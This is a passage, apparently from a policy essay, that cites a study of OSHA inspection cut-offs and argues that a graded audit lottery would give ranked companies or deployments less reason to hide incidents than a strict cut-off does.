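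It is unclear how strongly companies would compete in this way. Johnson and colleagues found that, among workplaces OSHA had not picked for inspection, those just above the cut-off had about as many injuries the next year as those just below. The threat of inspection alone apparently didn't make them safer, though a difference of about 12% in either direction would also fit the data. But employers learned that they were on the list only when an inspector arrived. Before that, they had at most a general warning from letters that OSHA sent to workplaces with high injury rates (described in Abt Associates' *The Effect of High-Rate Letters on OSC Requests*, 2024). Companies that could see their own rank might react more strongly.

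A graded lottery would make small manipulations less rewarding. With a strict cut-off after eighth place, moving from eighth to ninth reduces the chance of an audit from 100% to zero. If the chance fell gradually, say from 45% in eighth place to 40% in ninth, a company would gain little by hiding one incident. Even the deployment in fortieth place would have some chance of an audit.
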